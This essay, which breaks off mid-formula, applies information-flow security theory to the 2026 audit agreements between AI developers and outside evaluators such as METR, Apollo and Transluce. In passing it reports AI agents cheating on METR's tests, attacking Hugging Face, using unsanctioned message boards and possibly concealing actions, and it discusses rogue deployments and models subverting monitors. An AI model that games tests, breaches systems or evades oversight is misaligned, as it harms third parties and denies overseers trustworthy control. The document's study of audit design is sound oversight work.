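Zhang (2010) notes in *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* that this definition lets the middle party forward information without having seen it. In the example, Tuesday's approval clears everything the developer stored before it, including files the reviewer never opened. Zhang describes a stricter reading, under which reviewers can pass on only what they have received. Zhang also suggests counting only some of the middle party's actions as releases. Otherwise any routine action by the reviewer, such as filing a timesheet, would have the same effect as an approval.

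Fixing the route for releases does not stop an attacker from sending the wrong secret along it. Myers and colleagues give the example of a password checker that may reveal only whether a guess is right. An attacker can store some other secret as if it were a password, guess its value and use the checker to test the guess. Typical forms of intransitive noninterference accept this program because the answer comes out through the proper channel, but robust declassification rejects it.

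Some policies specify the place within a program's code instead of a route between levels. Sabelfeld and Sands show why this can matter with a deliberately odd program:

```
if (true) low = high * high;
else low = declassify(high * high);
```

The second line never runs, so the square of the secret always leaks through the first line, which contains no declassification. Delimited release accepts the program because the square is one of its escape hatches, but a policy about code location rejects it. In a company, the equivalent would be an auditor receiving a figure that the contract allowed, but through an employee's stray email instead of the agreed review.

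Researchers have sometimes disagreed about what violates such a policy. For example, a program might release one of two secrets, depending on whether a third secret is zero. Under a definition by Mads Dam, which Sabelfeld and Sands discuss, the programmer only has to mark the two possible releases as declassifications. Under another, by Heiko Mantel and Sands, the programmer must also declassify the result of the zero test, because it determines which secret is released.

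### Releases that wait for an event or a delay

Many audit restrictions would be temporary. A developer might want a score to stay secret until the model's launch, or an auditor's access to end with the contract. The original framework for intransitive noninterference assumed a fixed policy. Leslie's *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference* extended it to systems whose policies change while they run.

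The simplest timed policy ties a release to an event. For example, a shop may send out a software key once it has confirmation of payment. Stephen Chong and Myers write such rules as a sequence of levels and conditions attached to a piece of data, where each condition must hold before the data move to the next level. Event-based rules can also allow the release of either of two secrets but not both, by releasing each only if the other has not been released. A plain list of escape hatches cannot express this. Sabelfeld and Sands suggest such a rule for an encrypted message and its one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. Anyone who has both can read the whole message, while either alone reveals nothing about its content.

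A calendar embargo, such as "not before 1 March", is also a release after an event. The literature more often studies delay measured in computing effort. Under Dennis Volpano and Geoffrey Smith's definition of relative secrecy, an attacker cannot learn a whole secret in time that grows only as a fixed power of its length. Such a definition can justify publishing a hash of a long random password, which delimited release cannot properly justify. But it describes how the effort grows as secrets get longer, and does not guarantee that a particular secret will stay hidden for 30 days.

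### Policies that tighten again

Information can also become more secret over time. A shop may need a customer's card number during a purchase but have no right to use it afterwards. Computer scientists had written many definitions for such cases, but these used inconsistent terms and sometimes gave contradictory results for the same program. Li and Zhang's dynamic release brought them into a single framework. That framework had no way to check programs until *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (Ching and Zhang, 2026) supplied one.

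A label in this framework names a condition and the levels that apply before and after it changes. Ching and Zhang's three main examples are these:

| Data | Before the event | Event | After the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids in an auction | Secret | Bidding closes | Public |
| A customer's card number | The merchant may use it | The purchase is complete | Nobody may use it |
| A library book | The borrower, Alice, may read it | Alice returns the book | Alice may not read it, but may keep her notes |

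Other labels can switch back and forth each time a condition changes, which suits access that an owner may withdraw and later restore.

Changing labels complicate even the copying of data from one file to another. Suppose that a draft audit report is secret until launch and public afterwards, while a file about the model's training is permanently secret. Today both are equally secret, but copying a passage from the training file into the draft would release it at launch. Ching and Zhang's rule therefore looks ahead. Data with label p may flow into a place with label q, after a history σ of events, if

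for every possible continuation σ′ of σ, level(p, σ′) ≤ level(q, σ′).

The destination must be at least as secret as the source, both now and after anything that might happen later. The draft fails this test because its secrecy level will drop below the training file's if the launch happens.

The card number raises a harder problem, because an observer's knowledge normally only grows. The merchant saw the number during the purchase and still knows it afterwards, so no program could satisfy a rule that required the merchant not to know it then. Li and Zhang therefore examine each output separately, comparing what someone could learn about the secret from that output with what the policy allows at that moment. A program may print the card number during the purchase, but it fails the check if it prints the number again afterwards.

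The framework has two kinds of policy. A persistent policy lets a program repeat information it has already released, even after the rules have tightened, while a transient policy does not. The library book has a persistent policy, since Alice may look at her old notes, and the card number has a transient one.

Audit agreements would face the same choice. If an auditor may read internal documents for six days, a persistent policy would let the auditor's staff consult their notes afterwards, but not the documents. A transient policy would correspond to a contract that also required them to destroy their notes. Staff would remember what they had read under either policy, so a developer worried about that would have to restrict the initial access.

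Ching and Zhang's checker examines a program before it runs, and they proved that any program it accepts obeys its stated policy in every possible run. They built a version for the programming language Rust and used it on an electronic voting system and a system for managing conference reviews, with little loss of speed. To make checking feasible, they limit conditions to a predefined set of events that the program switches on and off. Programmers must also annotate each sensitive output with the events that make it safe. The checker rejects the program if an annotation's conditions are too weak, but if they are too strict, the program may silently withhold something that the policy would have allowed. Ching and Zhang leave open how to produce good annotations automatically, and assume that a programmer or another tool supplies them.

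### What the theory takes as given

All of these policies take earlier decisions as given. In the decentralised label model, a person's consent is required only if the label names them as an owner. If the developer labelled its log {Developer: Developer}, it could send Ana's conversation to an auditor, or to anyone else, without breaking any rules. The model provides no way to test whether a label lists the right owners.

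The policy's writer must also choose whom to treat as an attacker. If an audit policy treats only the auditor as untrusted, robust declassification limits how the auditor can steer the first release, but it doesn't protect against a developer who steers the second, for example by supplying an unusually well-behaved checkpoint for testing. To prevent that, the policy would have to mark the developer's evidence as untrusted too, and specify who may endorse it and after what checks. Timed policies similarly depend on who controls the events that trigger a release. A rule that releases a report "once the review is complete" gives little assurance if the developer alone decides when the review is complete.

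Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding *why* to their list of what, who, where and when, but left it out because the reasons for a release depend on the application and come before anyone writes the code. The theory also doesn't determine who should operate a declassifier. In their 1997 paper, Myers and Liskov describe a bank that needs to update its record of total assets after each customer's transaction, which requires information that belongs to both the bank and the customer. They give the job to a small program that acts for both. They suggest that the program could be a certified part of the bank's own software or belong to an audit facility outside the bank's control, with the same label rules in either case.

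## What do current agreements let auditors see and publish?

In the main AI audits of 2026, the developer largely decided what the auditor could see, and it could usually keep non-public information out of the published report. But during the year, auditors who had tested models over the internet began to work inside a developer's offices, and they gained clearer rights to tell readers what the developer had withheld.

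### Audits from March to June

METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in March looking for weaknesses in some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks largely by themselves).

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, covered internal models at four companies. The companies had the final say over which non-public evidence METR could publish, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a collection of METR's posts. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents in use at these companies plausibly had the means and a reason to start small "rogue deployments", METR's term for agents operating without any human knowing. Readers can check that conclusion only against public information and the evidence the companies agreed to release.

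METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the developer more say over the published text. METR could query the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and read raw reasoning traces. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report pilot and a setup guide for its coding software. In return, METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post.

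METR explains in a footnote that both sides informally understood this approval as a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. METR could also freely publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore cautions the public against relying on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

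OpenAI's right to block conclusions could have mattered here, because METR's own measurements were inconclusive. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion.

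METR also raised a problem that better publication terms would not have solved. If a future model misbehaves less often in tests, it may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that an auditor cannot tell which from traditional testing before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Six days at OpenAI

Auditors got closer access to those systems after an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and METR published their report on 26 August.

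The agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' main actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did copies of the models work together, and how?
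7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions closely resemble ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh and set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, although OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did in July in great detail, but could not say whether OpenAI should have stopped the behaviour earlier.

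Within those limits, the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset.

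This dependence on OpenAI affected the early drafts. During the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in a draft that this evidence was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. METR says the return visits substantially deepened its understanding and led it to expand and revise the report.

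The publication rule guaranteed METR and Redwood only the right to describe the scope and terms of their work at a high level. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to disclose each redaction, and the report states at the front that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but they know that METR was free to report a serious gap.

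METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning traces. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Such a limit protects the original wording better than the facts, since a good paraphrase can still tell readers what an agent was planning. OpenAI may have been more concerned about what the wording could reveal about its training methods. Distillation was probably not its main worry, since seventy more short passages would be of little use for training a rival model compared with the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint.

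OpenAI also influenced the report in ways that did not depend on its redaction right. It commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR says it was aware that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000. As long as audits are voluntary, some of this pressure would remain even without a redaction right, because a developer can decline to invite the auditor again.

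### The September pledges and the negotiations

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators more independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

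Anthropic also promised to admit embedded evaluators and give them the same access as employees, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September with a pledge of "employee-like access", as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Later that month, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers often accept such delays, because publishing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. The delay needs a firm end date, though, or a developer could keep an embarrassing finding from being published by leaving the problem unfixed.

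On 29 September, the evaluator Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that some serious risks appear when a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model.

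On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish in private negotiations, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said the companies feared for their trade secrets and worried that embedded evaluators might take what they learned to rivals. One of them said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

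These accounts describe bargaining positions in talks that were changing quickly, and the final terms may differ. They are also compatible with a narrow reading of the September pledges, under which a developer could leave an auditor's conclusions untouched but delete the evidence for them. Another person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk. For example, an auditor might conclude that a company's monitoring is inadequate because it covers only a small share of the computing power used in training. The company may consider the size of that share a trade secret, but readers need it to judge whether the auditor is right.

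Outsiders have continued to study Anthropic, and NPR mentions a recent report on how much the company uses AI to speed up the development of its models. But Anthropic does not appear to have published the terms on which it would admit embedded evaluators, so the public cannot yet compare Amodei's statements with a contract. OpenAI's agreements are easier to examine.

### OpenAI's November agreements

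On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of models) and the non-profit research laboratory Transluce. Transluce said in its own announcement that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI linked the pilots to its commitments under a White House accord, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not mention Altman's pledge.

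OpenAI says that assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The text that Mowshowitz quotes describes three of the assessments as follows:

| Auditor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | In the first stage: selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones; relevant training data and test results; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged; researchers who can explain the context |
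| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training by trial and reward) | Relevant checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which Goodfire's researchers analyse with their own software |

METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run and the agreed access. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's work is less like an audit, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes the extra help.

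OpenAI also set out protocols for all the pilots, covering matters such as a secure on-site workspace, dispute resolution and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The protocols include "cool off periods", which may be meant to address fears that evaluators will take secrets to rivals.

Critics told NPR that the pilots fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Lama Ahmad, who leads frontier assurance at OpenAI, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

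OpenAI and Von Arx seem to want different kinds of access. OpenAI's scoped access suits an auditor who already knows which questions to ask and which records would answer them. Von Arx wants employees to tell auditors about problems the auditors have not thought of, and a list of approved records is a poor way to find those.

### What Apollo may publish

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that places six Apollo staff inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will look for subversion, which means a model's attempts to defeat the measures that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. Apollo plans two public reports. The first will cover whether training rewarded subversion. The second will cover whether tests can provoke it, whether it happened while OpenAI used the models internally, and whether anyone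 could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo summarised its publication terms in posts that Mowshowitz reproduces. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how far they prevent readers from assessing those conclusions.

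Suppose Apollo finds that a monitor missed half the cases it should have caught. OpenAI could not demand that Apollo remove that finding just because it was embarrassing, but it could ask Apollo to take out the transcripts, the number of cases and the description of how the monitor worked. Readers would see the conclusion with little of its evidence, next to a note from Apollo that OpenAI had withheld the rest.

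This seems to be an improvement on the June terms, under which OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. But it is hard to enforce because it depends on OpenAI's reasons. The same detail can be both confidential and embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell which concern prompted its removal. Sabelfeld and Sands do not classify policies by the reasons for a release, but Apollo's agreement depends on those reasons. It also matters who decides whether something is confidential. Apollo writes that OpenAI may "request" redactions, while EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the company may remove confidential information from the final report, which would give OpenAI the final say.

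Apollo may not publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for two days during training. Apollo could not publish this on the engineer's word alone. It could publish the claim if OpenAI confirmed it in a formal attestation, or if Apollo found the gap in the monitoring records, although OpenAI might then ask to redact the details. If OpenAI refused to attest and Apollo could not access the records, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had refused an attestation and that this weakened a particular conclusion.

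Such a rule makes some sense because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over facts that exist only in employees' memories, which are the hardest for Apollo to confirm in another way. The value of the alternative, independent proof, therefore depends on how many records Apollo can see.

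OpenAI also has some control over who talks to Apollo. NPR reports that Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors may ask to speak with other employees. Still, someone who wanted to report a problem in confidence would have good reason not to approach Apollo, since OpenAI would find out before Apollo had heard the details.

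Apollo Research's strongest protection is its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers an essential part of the pilot. The METR and Redwood team had a similar right in August, though only at a high level. Apollo may also list the questions it could not assess and report any attestation that OpenAI refused. These rights make it harder for readers to mistake a restricted audit for a complete one, although they do not supply the missing evidence.

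### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo used that right within three weeks. In early December, its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes, Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. Researchers at Nightingale agreed that the limits could prevent a definitive result.

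OpenAI rejects this account as a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). The company had said the pilot would give Apollo access to models, training records and monitoring information, with staff support and computing resources.

The published terms do not settle who is right. Apollo's November announcement described an assessment of models "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment", which is wider than one part of one model's training. But OpenAI offered "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first stage, and did not say who would choose them. OpenAI could give Apollo very little and still satisfy that wording. Apollo was not entirely surprised by the limits, since it had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

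With such a narrow scope, Apollo could refute the claims it set out to test but could not convincingly support them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers must be able to show, among other things, that training did not encourage subversion and that models never attempted it during internal use. One clear counterexample would refute either claim, and Apollo might find one even in a small part of one training run. But finding nothing there would be weak evidence about the rest of that model's training, and weaker evidence about how OpenAI's other models behave when its staff use them.

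The disagreement was still unresolved on 5 December. If the pilot runs its full four months, it will continue until at least mid-March 2027.

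## What would an audit agreement look like as a formal policy?

Apollo and OpenAI could disagree about the scope of their pilot because the published terms left words such as "selected" and "relevant" undefined. Anyone who writes an agreement as a formal policy has to define such words or leave a visible blank. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, another of the November pilots, is a good example to use because Transluce published a fairly full summary of its terms. The formal version below is new, and neither party wrote or approved it. The contract may also contain details that the summary leaves out.

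### Transluce's terms

Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations, so it is judging OpenAI's tests more than its models. Post-training is the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. The evaluations test for problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task).

From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks of access on OpenAI's premises. They may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read raw reasoning traces. OpenAI also gives them selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents from its safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. They may also run some of their own tests and software. OpenAI approves each member of the team and may screen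 for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It pays for computing and equipment, but Transluce accepts no fee.

Transluce may ask for more access as the work goes on, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, how OpenAI answered and how the answers affected its conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, although Transluce may tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about internal-only models.

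The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This committee oversees major model releases and can delay them (OpenAI, 2025). If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI and can then appeal to executives and the committee. It can also approach the committee directly.

### The terms as rules

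The policy needs four security levels, from most to least secret: `openai`, `transluce`, `committee` and `public`. Anyone who may read one level may also read the less secret levels. OpenAI can therefore read everything, while Transluce can read whatever OpenAI has released to it. The committee ranks below Transluce because it receives the findings but, as far as the summary shows, not all the transcripts behind them.

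Information moves down these levels in six ways:

| Release | What | Who authorises it | From and to | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed access | Listed models, reasoning traces, tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | OpenAI | `openai` → `transluce` | During the six weeks |
| Extra access | Anything else that Transluce requests | OpenAI, case by case | `openai` → `transluce` | During the six weeks |
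| Full findings | The complete, unredacted findings | Both parties, in the agreement | `transluce` → `committee` | No date in the summary |
| Public report | Findings about released models, minus redactions | Transluce, subject to OpenAI's redactions | `transluce` → `public` | After OpenAI's review |
| Request log | Requests, answers and their effect on the conclusions | Transluce | `transluce` → `public` | No date in the summary |
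| Note on limits | A statement that OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions | Transluce | `transluce` → `public` | No date in the summary |

Programmers have drawn up similar tables for software. The lecture slides *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice* describe a poker program of about 4,500 lines, written by Askarov and Sabelfeld for players who distrust one another. Their table lists 14 declassifications, with what each releases, who may release it and at which stage of the game.

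In pseudocode, the audit policy might read:

```
access(item):              openai -> transluce
    allow if pilot_is_running
         and reader in approved_staff
         and (item in agreed_list or openai_approves(item))

full_findings(report):     transluce -> committee
    allow

public_report(passage):    transluce -> public
    allow if openai_review_is_over
         and passage not in redactions
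         and not about_internal_only_model(passage)

request_log(entry):        transluce -> public
    allow

limits_note(note):         transluce -> public
    allow if restrictions_affected_conclusions

anything else:             forbid
```

These few lines cover most of the summary, but somebody has to define the test that each name with underscores stands for, and several of these tests are hard to define.

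### Gaps that the rules expose

The parties need to agree on which date determines whether `about_internal_only_model` applies. Suppose Transluce tests an unreleased model in December, OpenAI launches it in February, and Transluce publishes its report in March. Transluce can publish the results in March if the model's status on the day of publication counts, but can never publish them if its status on the day of the test counts. If OpenAI launches the model in April instead, the parties also need to know whether Transluce may publish a supplement.

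Transluce does not address this case directly. It says its public information will relate to "assessments conducted on released models", which suggests that the date of the test matters, but the phrase could be read either way. A policy with timed labels could settle this in one line, for example by making the results secret until launch and public afterwards. It would also have to define when two versions count as the same model. If OpenAI trains the model further between December and February, and every change counts as producing a new model, the one Transluce tested will never be released.

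The ban covers results "related to" internal-only models, and this phrase is harder to interpret. Suppose OpenAI's deception test works on every released model but fails on the internal one. Under a strict reading, the ban requires noninterference, meaning that changing the internal results must never change the public report. Transluce would then have to publish the same report it would have published if the test had worked everywhere, and readers would think the test was better than it is. Under a looser reading, Transluce's overall verdict on the test would be an escape hatch that could reflect the internal result as long as Transluce published no details. Since Transluce's main subject is the quality of OpenAI's tests, the choice between these readings could change the report's central conclusion.

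The four levels also cannot keep a complaint private from OpenAI's executives, who can read everything, including a complaint about themselves that Transluce takes straight to the committee. A private complaint would need a label that names an owner and the permitted readers, such as {Transluce: Transluce, Committee}. The summary does not specify whether complaints to the committee stay private.

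No rule lets the committee publish anything, so the last line of the code forbids it. A contract may instead allow publication by default, since people are generally free to do what no agreement or law forbids. The formal policy would stop the committee from publishing a finding that executives had redacted, but a contract might not apply to the committee at all. A real policy would need an explicit rule about what the committee may publish.

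The summary gives no time limit for OpenAI's review either. One may exist, because OpenAI says its protocols for the pilots cover publication and disclosure periods. Without a limit, `openai_review_is_over` might never become true.

### Attestation as endorsement

Transluce's summary has no equivalent of Apollo's rule that employees' remarks need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof before publication. But OpenAI told NPR that assessors have a process for obtaining such statements, so the rule may also apply to other assessors.

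In the language of information flow, the rule requires somebody to endorse an employee's untrusted remark:

```
if (openai_attests(remark) or records_show(remark))
    finding = endorse(remark);
```

Sabelfeld and Sands suggest that the questions of what, who, where and when apply to endorsement as well as declassification. For instance, a system might trust a message only after it verifies a digital signature. They also propose "robust endorsement", under which untrusted information must not influence the decision to endorse.

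Whether the attestation rule meets this standard depends on which party one distrusts. If OpenAI distrusts the employee, requiring its own formal statement seems a sensible check. But a member of the public may distrust OpenAI, which benefits from a good report. To that person, the rule lets an untrusted party decide which claims about itself become trusted. Independent records avoid this problem only if OpenAI cannot alter them or choose which ones Apollo sees.

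Attestation also combines confirming that a claim is true with permitting its publication. If OpenAI refuses to attest, readers cannot tell whether the claim was false, unproven, or true but secret. Under a better rule, OpenAI would first tell the auditor, in confidence, whether the claim is true, and then decide separately whether to request a redaction. The auditor would then know whether to rely on the claim, even if the public did not.

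### Four tests of the policy

Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles as sanity checks on definitions of security. They compare ten definitions, including one they invented as a bad example, and eight violate at least one principle. They treat each violation as a possible weakness that somebody should explain, but do not insist that every definition satisfy all four principles. They wrote the principles for programs, so applying them to an audit agreement goes somewhat beyond their intended use.

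**Semantic consistency** requires a definition to give the same verdict on two programs that do the same thing, provided that they differ only in parts that declassify nothing. Consider:

```
if (secret > 0) public = 1;
else public = 1;
```

This program always stores 1, so it is equivalent to `public = 1`. A crude checker might accept that line but reject the longer program because it mentions a secret.

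The audit policy has a similar flaw. Suppose Transluce writes in a draft that a test missed 40% of deceptive answers, and OpenAI adds that passage to `redactions`. Transluce could then write that the test missed two in five, because the new wording is not on the list. Strictly, the principle does not apply to text that Transluce is declassifying, but Sabelfeld and Sands mention a possible extension to such cases, as long as the new version releases no more than the old one. The policy could fix the flaw by listing the facts that OpenAI wants to withhold instead of the passages that contain them. That would also protect Transluce, because OpenAI could not remove one sentence as secret while leaving the same fact elsewhere.

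**Conservativity** requires that without any declassification, security should mean exactly noninterference. The program

```
public = secret;
```

must fail, while

```
if (secret > secret) public = 0;
```

must pass, because no number is greater than itself and the assignment never happens. One definition by Chong and Myers wrongly rejects the second program, because it relies on a checker that does not work out whether the condition can ever be true.

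If every rule except "anything else: forbid" is deleted from the audit policy, nothing that depends on OpenAI's secrets may reach anyone else, so the policy passes this test. The test also reveals that none of the six releases covers announcements, although Transluce told the public in its announcement that OpenAI has at least one internal-only model. That fact probably surprised few people, but the announcement of another audit might reveal an unannounced model or a secret project.

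**Monotonicity of release** requires that adding declassifications to a secure program never makes it insecure. Sabelfeld and Sands give an example that works roughly like this:

```
if (secret == 42) public = declassify(public);
else public = public;
```

The declassification releases nothing, because `public` was already public and neither line changes its value. But under a definition by Mantel and Sands, an observer can see that a declassification has happened and so learns whether the secret is 42, which makes the program insecure. Removing the word `declassify` makes the program secure.

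Sabelfeld and Sands see this as a flaw that can be fixed simply by ignoring declassifications that reveal nothing. In an audit, however, outsiders can often see that such a declassification took place. If Transluce's request log shows that OpenAI approved one request for access and declined another, the pattern may reveal something regardless of what the documents contain. The audit policy fails this principle for the same reason as the program. Adding a rule that lets Transluce announce each approval or refusal could reveal a secret even if every document it published was already public.

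**Non-occlusion** requires that a permitted release must not hide another leak. For this principle, Sabelfeld and Sands use their deliberately bad definition, which calls a program secure if any two runs look the same to an observer or at least one of them performs a declassification. It accepts

```
public1 = declassify(average);
public2 = secret;
```

because the first line performs a declassification, even though the second prints the secret. The bad definition satisfies the other three principles, so those three alone give little assurance.

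The audit policy's request log creates the same danger. Transluce may publish any entry, and an entry could read: "We asked for more transcripts of the internal model disabling its monitor. OpenAI declined." That would disclose a result about an internal-only model through a permitted release. The policy could prevent this by limiting each entry to a few fixed fields, such as the type of material, the date and the answer. OpenAI might instead ask for the right to redact the log, but then it could hide its own refusals.

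### What a visible redaction reveals

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one audit in five finds a serious problem, and that the developer redacts the main figures in 90% of those audits and in 30% of the others. Out of 100 audits, readers would see redactions in 18 with a serious problem and 24 without one. A reader who saw a redaction would therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 20% to about 43% (18 of 42). A reader who saw an unredacted report would lower it to about 3% (2 of 58).

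If the developer always redacted the same kinds of figures, whatever they showed, the chance would stay at 20% and the redaction would reveal nothing about the result. A formal policy can express this requirement as noninterference, which means that changing the result must not change which parts of the report are missing. Transluce could apply this to its internal-only results by stating in every version of the report that it had left them out.

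Transluce's note on limits is different because whether it appears depends on what Transluce found. Transluce may publish the note if the restrictions "meaningfully" affected its conclusions. If the internal model behaved much like the released ones, leaving out its results would make little difference, and Transluce would have no reason to add a note. If the internal model behaved much worse, a note would be justified, and a careful reader could guess why. Under a strict reading, the note might itself violate the ban on internal-only results.

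The parties could avoid this by printing the same warning in every report, but then readers would not know how far to discount a particular one. A useful warning has to reveal something about what is missing. The policy should therefore treat the warning as an escape hatch, and the parties should agree on how much it may disclose. They might allow three grades: the missing material has no effect on the conclusion, some effect, or an effect so large that readers should not rely on the conclusion.

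A refusal to grant access works the same way. If OpenAI declines every request for source code, a refusal reveals little about any particular piece of code, but if it usually agrees and suddenly declines, readers will wonder what it is protecting. That suspicion may be unfair, and a developer who expects it may prefer to negotiate a narrow scope in advance so that fewer refusals appear in the log.

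### A ceiling without a floor

So far, the policy allows or forbids releases but never requires one. If OpenAI gave Transluce no models, transcripts or documents, and Transluce published nothing, neither would break any rule in the code.

Declassification policies normally limit what a program may release without requiring it to release anything. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that delimited release, for example, does not require a program to release what its escape hatches permit. For a payroll program, this does no harm to the employees whose salaries it protects. An audit serves people who need information, so its policy must set a minimum for disclosure as well as a maximum.

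Transluce's agreement does set some minimums for what must be shared. Its staff *will* have access to at least one internal-only model, and the committee *will* receive the full findings. The translation turned both promises into permissions. In the poker program, players may reveal their secret keys at the end so that others can check the game. A declassification policy can permit this, but the rules of poker have to require it.

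The mathematics of the ceiling can also express a floor. Let m and n be two possible sets of facts about a model, and let s(m) be what the observer sees if m is true. Let e be the information that the policy permits and f the information that it requires. Then

- ceiling: e(m) = e(n) implies s(m) = s(n);
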